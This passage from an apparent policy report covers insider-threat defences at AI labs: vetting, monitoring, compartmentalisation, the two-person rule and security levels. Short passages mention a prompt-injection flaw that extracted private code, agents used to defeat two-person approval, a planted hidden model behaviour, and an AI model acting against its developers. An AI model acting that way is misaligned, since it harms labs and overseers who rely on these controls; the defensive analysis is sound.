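If the lab refuses an applicant, it should give her written reasons and have someone who was not involved in the decision consider her reply. The US government does something similar for contractors' staff. Officials send the applicant a statement of reasons, and she can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, question witnesses and take the result to an appeal board. The Department of Defense directive that sets out this procedure covers citizens who need a clearance and immigrants who need limited access to classified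 information. It does not cover access to the most closely held intelligence.

An appeal takes someone at the lab a few hours. It can correct a mistaken identity or a misunderstood bank transfer, and it forces the lab to state a reason it could defend in a discrimination case.

### Continuous vetting and departure

Continuous vetting checks people repeatedly throughout their employment, rather than once or every few years. Under the older American system, investigators rechecked people with Top Secret clearance about every five years and people with Secret clearance about every ten. By October 2021 the Pentagon had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, more than three million people, in a system that automatically searches criminal, financial, travel and other records. An official reviews any alert before anyone loses access.

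A lab has no access to most of those records. With the engineer's consent, it can repeat the credit and court checks. It can also check whether her use of its systems fits her work, and ask her to update her form and report new foreign contacts and outside jobs. If she reports a cousin's new job at a ministry, the lab should thank her and decide whether anything needs to change. If it revokes her access the next morning, her colleagues will stop reporting such changes.

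When an employee leaves, the lab should close their accounts that day, collect their devices and review long-term records of what they copied. Google questioned Linwei Ding about one set of uploads before he resigned, and checking his whole upload history then could have uncovered the earlier ones.

### British security vetting

Britain gives everyone in government service a basic check covering identity, the right to work, about three years of employment history and unspent criminal convictions. For Security Check, the clearance for regular access to Secret material, United Kingdom Security Vetting (the government's vetting agency) adds a financial check, a fuller criminal-record check and a search of the Security Service's records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, adds a detailed look at the person's finances, a long personal interview and interviews with people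 who know them.

People without British citizenship can get UK security clearance, although departments reserve some posts for British citizens. Residence matters more, because investigators need records to check. They usually want five years in the UK for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A Canadian who has lived in London for fifteen years may therefore be easier to clear than a Briton who grew up in Dubai. The United States grants full clearances only to citizens.

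Government and contractor staff who lose a clearance can appeal within their organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel does not hear appeals from outside job applicants.

In both countries, a company can have its staff cleared only if they need access for government work. A lab whose secrets are purely commercial can't request clearances just because its model weights are valuable.

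### How the checks grow with access

The US government assesses how sensitive a post is before it investigates the person. The federal personnel office's *Position Designation System with Glossary* (OPM, 2017) sorts national security posts into three sensitivity levels by how much damage the holder could do.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply the same idea to AI labs. Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The standard is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, and its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. Under the draft, a lab assigns every post to one of five levels:

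| Level | Screening | What the access agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form; repeat screening every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Background form | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Travel notification; acceptance of the two-person rule |
| 5 | As level 4; repeat screening every 13 months | Rules for handling weights; limits on later work |

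The engineer would be at level 4 or 5, depending on whether she could access the weights. Monitoring also increases with level, from account audits and periodic criminal-record checks at the lowest to close observation of work on restricted systems at the highest.

The draft is surprisingly strict at the lower levels. It requires everyone to fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long government form for clearance applicants, while under Just Security's approach most employees need only a check of their legal status and official lists. Just Security's approach seems better for someone with no access to secrets, because the lab would learn little about the safety of its weights from a marketing assistant's debts and relatives. The limits on later work would also conflict with California's ban on non-compete agreements.

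Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. They also ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a capable state, and say a lab may need the government's help.

### What labs say they do

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin. OpenAI said only that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously. Neither statement gives a rejection rate or explains how an applicant can challenge a decision.

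In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who served twice as a deputy director of the CIA.

Other claims are harder to check. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. It attributed its account of the companies' measures to an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans.

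Unlike most software companies, former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit. But their old agencies could consult secret records and require polygraph tests, and the officers can do neither at a lab.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known test of screening is of the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one innocent employee are picked at random, the spy's result will look more deceptive 90% of the time.

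The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The council calculated the results for two cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to protect innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first cut-off, about 200 innocent people fail for every spy who does. At the second, the number falls to about 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. As with a nationality ban, the problem arises mostly because spies are rare.

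Real results would probably be worse. The council thought 0.90 was higher than the evidence justified for screening, because most studies had tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft, and an examiner who asks an applicant about her whole life has no such event to ask about. A trained spy may also use countermeasures. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

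Using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further helps if investigators can pick out the eight spies among the 1,606 people who fail at the first cut-off. At ten hours per person, the agency would need about eight investigators for a year, which it could afford. But if it had a reliable way to identify the spies, it would hardly need the polygraph. In practice, many people would spend months under suspicion, and some would never clear their names.

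Most American labs can't use the polygraph on applicants, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids private employers to do so, with narrow exceptions. The arithmetic still applies to any other test used to find a few spies in a large workforce, such as a personality questionnaire or a program that scores employees' behaviour.

### What continuous vetting and monitoring find

The evidence for continuous vetting is better, although it mostly concerns ordinary misconduct. A 2014 White House review of security checks described an Army trial of automated record searches on 3,370 people. About 22 per cent had not reported damaging information that had appeared on record since their last investigation. The Army suspended or revoked access for about 3 per cent of the whole group because the information was serious enough. The problems included debts, drug use and domestic abuse.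 An intelligence service can exploit such problems, but the trial did not show that any of these people had spied.

In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Ted Senator and colleagues tested behavioural monitoring on the computer records of about 5,500 employees at one company. A separate team had added records of invented thefts and other misuse. The best program scored 0.979 on the same accuracy index used for the polygraph. Among the 50 most suspicious days of individual activity, invented misconduct was 65 times as common as in the data as a whole.

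That result is impressive, but the rarity of misconduct again limits its use. If one in 10,000 days of activity involved real misconduct, only about one in 150 of the days on such a list would involve any. The invented offenders also did not include spies who had studied the monitoring system.

Monitoring is more useful when it is focused on a few specific actions, such as copying a model's weights. Very few employees have a good reason to do this, so a lab can investigate every attempt.

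### Cleared people who spied

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash, a warning sign that a standard check of his financial records could have found. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, but the CIA was slow to follow up, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test and identified him only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's files.

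Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. She was an American citizen, and she spied out of conviction, so investigators had no unexplained income to find. In 1994 she passed a polygraph test. A colleague reported his suspicions two years later, but the agency did not find enough to act on, and she kept her access until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

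Jack Teixeira, a leaker rather than a spy, posted military secrets to friends online. He held a Top Secret clearance as a member of the Air National Guard while the newer system of continuous vetting was in place. Between September 2022 and January 2023, people in his unit repeatedly saw him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

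In three of these cases, a colleague noticed something before the arrest. A lab could therefore gain more from making concerns easy to report and following up properly than from buying a more elaborate test. But colleagues also report people for being foreign or odd, so whoever receives a report should ask what the person did.

### Does screening deter spies?

A list of spies who passed screening leaves out screening's successes. Nobody can count the agents who never applied because they expected a background check, or the employees who turned down a bribe because they had to disclose their finances. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph might deter some people and lead others to confess, but it found little research on the size of either effect.

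Screening can also raise a foreign intelligence service's risk of exposure. Suppose a service wants to place one agent in a lab, and each person it approaches has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach. If the lab would hire anybody, the service needs one willing recruit and runs a 20 per cent risk of exposure. If vetting would reject four out of five of its recruits, the service may have to approach five people, and the chance that at least one reports it rises to 67 per cent.

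These numbers are invented, and a patient intelligence service could choose someone with a clean record, as Cuba did with Montes. But the example gives a good reason for vetting that does not depend on knowing what anyone is thinking. It also shows why vetting should not frighten staff. If people fear they will lose their jobs for reporting an approach, and the chance of a report falls to 5 per cent, a service that makes five approaches runs only a 23 per cent risk of exposure.

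Deterrence is a stronger reason for predictable checks on identity, finances and undisclosed work than for a secret score, because people can't be deterred by a rule they don't know about. A false sense of safety may also lead the lab to neglect its other precautions.

### Who should do the vetting?

A lab knows what its staff work on and which files they open. The government has intelligence reports and border records that the lab will never see. Each could therefore find things the other would miss.

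The Trump administration has offered to help AI companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The agencies may offer help that includes "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not define that assistance, which could range from advice on an application form to a search of classified records, and it gives companies no legal right to receive it.

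On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine questions to each of nine AI companies and asked for written answers by 26 May. They asked, among other things, how the companies vet people with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights, how many Chinese nationals they employ, and whether any posts are closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

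The questions about access are good, but the count of Chinese nationals would have included Ding and not Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is Saudi, or any American who sells secrets. If companies think a low number will please the senators, they will have a reason to reject Chinese applicants without looking at their ties or conduct.

Banks raised the subject again on 7 October, asking the Pentagon to find out what controls the leading companies have and where the gaps are. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he cited Ding's conviction for economic espionage, although a judge had thrown out those counts in August. The military's growing use of the companies' models was a better argument, since a saboteur at a lab could now affect operations.

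Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. California's disclosure rules, which Tom Lyons criticised in his Senate testimony, would then matter less. This arrangement would protect informants, but the lab could not tell whether a warning about the engineer from Chengdu was based on a secret meeting with an intelligence officer or on her brother's job at the bank.

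Requiring full government clearances would cause other problems. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It finds that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and the highest level takes from six months to more than a year. It also finds that the citizenship requirement excludes many experts, and that the rules on past drug use may put off others, particularly in Silicon Valley. A lab that required clearances for its main research posts would lose much of its staff while it waited for clearances to be granted.

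Vetting also creates files that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had gone through background investigations. American officials blamed China. A lab's files could list the debts, relatives and personal troubles of everyone with access to the model weights. The lab should collect only what it needs for each post, store the files separately from its ordinary systems and delete them when they are no longer useful.

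It would be reasonable to let labs make hiring decisions and to limit government checks to the few people who can move the model weights or disable safeguards. For those jobs, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine any secret warning about an applicant and hear the applicant's side. NSPM-11 allows this arrangement but does not require it.

The proposed Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers disclose their precautions. Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. It covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth a total of at least $100 million, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), they would have to report their vetting policies,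 access controls and any known or suspected security incidents, and confirm the information every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security.

The bill would give the Pentagon information without setting a standard for vetting. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill's guidance on insider risk would be voluntary. The bill would not cover a lab with no direct or indirect Pentagon business, however capable its models were.

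S. 5601 is not law. It was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee in mid-October, according to the latest reports. Its sponsors could try to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill, and a House member has proposed a similar amendment on voluntary guidance. But the defence bill's own prospects after the November elections were uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress does not pass S. 5601 before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

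## How can access be divided so that one person can do little harm?

A lab can arrange its work so that an employee who turns against it can take or damage only a small part of what it owns. The controls that do this apply to everyone with the same job, so the lab doesn't have to guess correctly who is loyal. Google, for example, could not have learned from a background check what Linwei Ding would do three years after it hired him. These controls can protect model weights well and training runs fairly well, but they do much less to protect methods that employees remember.

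### What each control protects

| Control | Theft of weights | Loss of algorithmic secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | Strong: few people can reach the files | Partial: fewer people know each method | Partial: fewer people can change a training run |
| Separate projects | Adds little | The best protection available | Confines damage to one project |
| Two-person rule | Strong | Weak: nobody needs approval to remember | Strong, if the second person checks the change |
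| Limits on outgoing data | Strong | None | None |
| Logging | May reveal a copy in progress | Records who opened a document, but not who talked about it | Helps trace a harmful change |
| Independent review | Catches code written to copy the weights | None | Strong for code, weaker for data |

Under need-to-know access, employees can open only what their work requires. The Frontier Model Forum recommends applying the same rule to software, since a program with broad permissions is as useful to a thief as a colleague with them. Employees also tend to accumulate access, because they often keep their old permissions when they change teams. A lab can prevent this by giving each permission an end date.

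Compartmentalisation divides a lab's work into projects and stops members of one project from reading another's files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats it as the main defence for unpublished methods. Such methods are scattered across code, documents, chats and people's memories, so a lab can't lock them in one place as it can with model weights. If ten projects each hold one important method, a disloyal researcher on one project leaves with only that project's method.

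The two-person rule suits rare and dangerous actions, such as copying the weights, changing a large training run or switching off a log. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the computer system enforce it, for example by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can unlock the files alone. But the rule achieves little if the second person approves requests without reading them. The approver needs to see what a colleague wants to copy, where it will go and why, and should receive few enough requests to consider each one.

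A cap on outgoing data makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that someone who has taken over the software still can't raise it. At one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take weeks, but the model could still send out roughly 170,000 English words of answers every second. That is enough for a lab's own staff, though not necessarily for a popular public product. The cap wouldn't stop someone from stealing a training method, because a one-page description would get through in a few thousandths of a second.

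Logs help only if someone reads them, as Google learned when it discovered Ding's first uploads more than a year and a half after they happened. People should also be unable to edit the logs of their own actions. For stronger protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest storing important logs on media that nobody can overwrite, and giving each reader of a sensitive document a slightly different copy so that the lab can tell whose copy leaked.

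In an independent review, someone outside the team checks a change to code or training data before it takes effect. Code is easier to check because a reviewer can read a change line by line, while nobody can read all the data. If a saboteur slips 250 harmful documents into a collection of ten million and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random, she has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 250, and she might not recognise it. The lab would do better to record who added each batch and check batches of unclear origin most closely.

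### An access table for four people

Suppose an invented lab has already encrypted its weights, separated its projects and set up a secure workspace for weapons tests. Four of its staff have the following access:

| Person | Can open | Needs someone else's approval to | Could take alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on training methods | Her project's code and results | Start a large training run or read another project's results | Her own project's methods, from memory |
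| Weapons-risk evaluator | An unreleased model with some safeguards off, and the test records | Move any record out of the test workspace | Dangerous answers he remembers, and ways around the safeguards |
| Infrastructure engineer | The machines that hold the weights, and their technical documents | Copy the weights, or change the data cap or the logs | Designs for the computing system, much like what Ding took |
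| Executive | Plans, budgets and summaries from every project | Open any code, weights or test records | Release dates, details of negotiations and a list of which ideas worked |

None of the four can take the weights alone, but each can still take something valuable. The executive's list might be worth more to a rival than any one method, because it would save the rival from testing ideas that fail.

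Two people working together can do more:

| Pair | What they gain | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and infrastructure engineer | She writes a harmful change to the training code and he installs it | A reviewer from another team |
| Researcher and evaluator | She plants a hidden behaviour and he reports the model as safe | Another evaluator who repeats some of the tests |
| Researcher and executive | Her method, plus knowledge of which other projects to target | Summaries that leave out technical detail |
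| Evaluator and infrastructure engineer | Dangerous answers, and no record that anyone asked for them | Logs that neither of them can alter |
| Evaluator and executive | They hide a bad test result | A direct line from the evaluation team to the board |
| Infrastructure engineer and executive | The weights, if she can order an exception | A rule that executives cannot waive the second approval |

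The most dangerous pair might be two infrastructure engineers, one to request a copy of the weights and one to approve it. Suppose twenty engineers may do either. If the requester chooses the approver, two accomplices succeed every time. If a computer picks the approver at random from the other nineteen, the request goes to the accomplice only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise to an honest colleague. Requiring two approvers would stop any pair but would add delay. The US government's security guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, recommends rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

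The lab has to limit rotation to approvals, though. If it also moves researchers from project to project, each of them gradually and legitimately learns the methods of several projects, and keeping the projects separate no longer protects much.

Access controls cannot stop a researcher from revealing what they remember. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit careless former employees. They also thought the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

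### RAND's five security levels

Specialists usually describe a lab's security on a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND in 2024. A lab's level depends on the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
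| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 includes insider threats, but it may offer less protection than that suggests. A lab at SL3 could probably stop a resentful engineer acting alone, but it may need SL4 or SL5 if a capable intelligence service directs and equips that engineer. The levels rest on expert judgement about which measures would be enough, because nobody has tested them against a state's full effort.

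Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in July 2026. They added six attack methods to the 38 in the 2024 report, including shoulder surfing, hidden recorders inside the building and friendly conversations designed to draw out information. A lab may reasonably aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets.

A hypothetical example shows how compartments tighten with each level. Dr Chen, a data researcher, wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At level 1, which has only basic protections, she can open the other team's files and read the whole recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, each project has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and the summary travels through a channel that alerts the security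 team because the two projects have never exchanged anything.

By level 4, two members of the other team must approve the transfer, the projects use separate encryption keys, and Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, and two people carry the reply on a removable drive to a handover point.

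In this example Dr Chen gets most of what she needs at every level, but by level 5 a question that once took a few minutes could plausibly take days. She also can no longer ask follow-up questions, which much research depends on.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard in March 2026 to help labs prepare for SL5, the highest security level. Their task force wants a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Some measures involve new buildings and changes to chip designs, so labs would have to start on them years earlier.

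Under the draft, the lab develops its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only code that reviewers have tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, in confined environments that cannot reach the weights.

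At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the rooms, visitors need an escort, and interlocking doors stop people from following a colleague in. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. An office in San Francisco could join the network if the lab built it to the same standard.

Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer too large for the data cap must travel on an encrypted drive. Labs that train one model across several data centres may find these rules unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this as an open question. They also require the lab to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes automated checks, and people review what the checks flag. They concede that current detection tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the draft protects less well against poisoned data than against theft.

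### Where labs stand

Public assessments of the labs' security are informed guesses. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, put most labs between SL2 and SL3 in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, gave a similar estimate in *Security*. She said that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few advanced ones had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Both speakers wanted labs to invest more in security, but both also knew people who did the work.

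Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) thought that most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures, though they did not rate individual labs. In Dr Chen's story, they label level 1 "current best practice". If that label is accurate, many labs still let any employee read most internal research and protect their methods less well than their weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared rules for AI with those in industries such as nuclear power. They said that differences between labs are likely to persist while security remains voluntary.

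Most of what labs disclose about their own practice concerns their buildings. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's superintelligence lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Both descriptions come from the Financial Times, as cited by Constantin.

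Walls like these protect whiteboards, screens and conversations, which network controls don't cover. They would make it harder to do what prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of, but they don't protect against someone who is allowed inside.

In May 2025 Anthropic said that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people and that it had introduced preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that held them. It hoped to lower the limits until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. But its security standard at the time explicitly excluded threats from sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The two measures probably help against such people anyway, but Anthropic did not claim that they were enough.

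### AI assistants and internal search

An employee once had to ask many colleagues or open many folders to learn what a whole company was doing. An AI assistant connected to the company's documents, code and messages can now give her a summary in a minute. If Alfozan had asked forty colleagues the questions he allegedly typed into OpenAI's AI tools, he would probably have aroused suspicion sooner.

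The simplest mistake is to give a coding assistant wider permissions than the people who use it have. A researcher who can't open another project's code may then see a few lines of it in the assistant's suggestions as she writes her own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related weakness in GitHub's coding assistant, which in 2025 let an attacker use hidden instructions to extract secrets from other people's private code.

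A lab can limit its internal AI assistant to searching files that the person asking is already allowed to open. But a model that has learned a secret method from its training data may reveal it to anyone, and file permissions won't prevent that. A lab should therefore keep its most sensitive methods out of the training data, or restrict the resulting model to people who already know them.

Even when permissions are correct, an AI assistant can combine scattered details into a method that an employee would not otherwise have learned. Suppose twenty documents each mention one detail, and a researcher is allowed to open all twenty. She would probably never have found and combined the details herself, but the assistant can do it on request. File access logs would record only twenty ordinary openings, so a log of prompts and answers is as useful here as it is for export control. The lab could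 have a person review any case where an employee's questions suddenly range across several unrelated projects.

Such a log would also be sensitive, because it would contain the lab's secrets in convenient form, along with employees' questions about their health or visas. The lab should tell staff that it keeps the log, separate it by project, and require two people to approve any search of it. It should also apply the same alerts to everyone, whatever their nationality.

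AI agents can also undermine the two-person rule. If an engineer's agent requests a copy of the weights and another agent he controls approves it, only one person is involved. A lab can avoid this by recording which person is responsible for each agent and requiring approval from a different person. Agents can also produce more code than reviewers have time to read. The lab then has to slow changes that affect weights and training runs, or accept that its review has become a formality.

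Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that acts against its developers as a kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would hinder such a model, but their draft does not yet include measures specifically against it.

### What divided access costs

When access is divided, researchers lose time requesting information and miss ideas they would have picked up by chance. Scientists at Los Alamos complained about this during the Second World War. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

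Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a lab would need an eighth of the original computation after two years. If compartments slowed its progress by a tenth, it would need about 23 per cent more than that. But by the same rough calculation, a rival eight months behind would immediately halve the computation it needs if it stole all the lab's methods.

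Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how likely such a theft is and how much of it they would prevent, and nobody has good figures for either. Even so, the trade-off favours strict separation for the few methods that make up most of a lab's lead, and light rules for everything else. The experts in the RAND study mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, and disagreed more about whether the security was worth the expense.

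Separate teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, and each experiment can use a great deal of computing time. To prevent this, the lab can let a few coordinators see every project and tell a team when someone has already tried its idea, without explaining the details. This works, but it makes the coordinators the best targets in the lab. The lab should keep their number small and pay particular attention to their access and to any reports that someone has approached them.

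Access is harder to restrict for safety staff, because they can't judge a model they aren't allowed to examine. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights. Under the SL5 draft, they would have to work in an enclave and have every program tested and signed before running it, which suits routine tests much better than open-ended investigation. They could develop their methods on less capable models outside the enclave and bring in only the finished code. That is reasonable for many studies, but dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable model. The lab should therefore have reviewers available to approve safety code quickly, and the team that built the model should not decide what its inspectors can see.

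For some methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest level, level 5, restricts access to people cleared by a single government, with no routine access for foreign staff. It also includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly housing on site. Thiergart argued that labs don't have time to switch to an all-American workforce and that some of their foreign staff may be irreplaceable. A lab could adopt level 5's separate rooms, keys and approvals without the citizenship rule, and would keep most of the protection that doesn't depend on guessing who is loyal.

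Finally, people who see less of one another's work are less likely to notice when something is wrong. Colleagues raised concerns about Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes before their arrests, and strict compartments might have hidden the signs from them. Defenders of compartments can answer that the two-person rule requires a witness for every sensitive action. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays for people in powerful posts, because a replacement may discover what the usual person has been hiding.

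These measures work against an employee who deceives the lab, but not when the lab's managers are hiding a dangerous test result. In that case, employees need a way to report concerns to someone outside their project who has permission to read its files and doesn't answer to its manager.

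## Who gives the orders when staff answer to different governments?

Access controls only work if everyone accepts the same authority to set them, and staff in a multinational team may not. An engineer's manager might tell her to start a training run while a ministry in her home country tells her to stay out of it. Or her manager might want a result kept confidential while an official from her home country asks for a copy. One country's law may even require what another's forbids.

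What a foreign staff member should do depends partly on her home government's role in the organisation. In an ordinary company, it has none. A German engineer at a Californian lab has one employer, and the German government has no right to direct her work, although German law may still bind her in some ways. The host country's government has much more power over her because it can act through her employer. For example, a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to lock out foreign staff.

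The lab directs a secondee's daily work, but his home ministry decides his next promotion and can call him back. The secondment agreement should specify who may discipline him and what he may report home.

In a joint project of several states, a staff member's home government is one of the owners. A British official who wants to change the work can raise it on the governing board, but if he calls a British engineer instead, he bypasses the management that all the partners agreed to.

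In each of these settings, the team can treat instructions from outside the same way it treats approaches by foreign officials, asking members to report them and not punishing those who do. If an engineer then tells her manager that her government forbids her to work on a weapons test, the manager only has to find someone else to do the work.

### The Quebec Agreement

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented case of a secret technical project with staff from several countries. Britain had started its own bomb research earlier, under the code name Tube Alloys. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British and were giving them much less information.

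Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation on the atomic bomb when they approved the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. The committee worked "subject to the control of the respective Governments", so it could not overrule either of them.

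The agreement promised full exchange between scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the research. The countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants only under special arrangements that the committee approved. Since the main plants were American, this gave the United States considerable control over the industrial knowledge Britain would need to build its own bomb. The agreement also let the American president set the terms on which Britain would share in any commercial benefits after the war.

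None of its articles covered a British scientist who received conflicting orders from an American manager and his own government.

### The British mission at Los Alamos

Leslie Groves, the American general who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. He first planned to commission the scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, as army officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract instead. Bacher's letter accepting a job there also served as his resignation, effective on the day the army militarised the laboratory, if it ever did.

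J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, accepted fences, censored mail and barriers between the laboratory and the project's other sites. But he insisted on open discussion among scientists inside the laboratory, including a regular colloquium that Groves regarded as a security risk. Oppenheimer thought scientists would solve problems faster if they knew what their colleagues were doing, and would work harder if they knew what the work was for.

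The physicist Richard Feynman later described a case that supports Oppenheimer. At Oak Ridge, workers who purified uranium did not know what it was for, and stored it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. By Feynman's account, the army let him explain the danger to them only because he said, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

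About two dozen scientists came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Groves had wanted them to work as a separate group under their leader, James Chadwick, who would assign their work. The laboratory instead spread them through most of its divisions and kept them out of plutonium chemistry and metallurgy. They took daily direction from the laboratory but belonged to a mission that answered to London, much as secondees would today.

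This arrangement worked well during the war, probably because both governments wanted to get the bomb before Germany did. A joint AI project might not have such a clear shared goal.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the mission, had refused to take British citizenship because he hoped to return to Poland, and Groves waived the usual citizenship condition for him. In late 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up building a bomb, and he left the project on grounds of conscience. American security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union. Nobody charged him, and no good evidence against him has come to light, but a colleague who had taken British citizenship did spy while he remained on the project.

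### How Klaus Fuchs passed British vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. In 1940 the British interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada. After his release, Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, hired him in 1941 for bomb research at Birmingham. Fuchs began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence that year and became a British subject in 1942.

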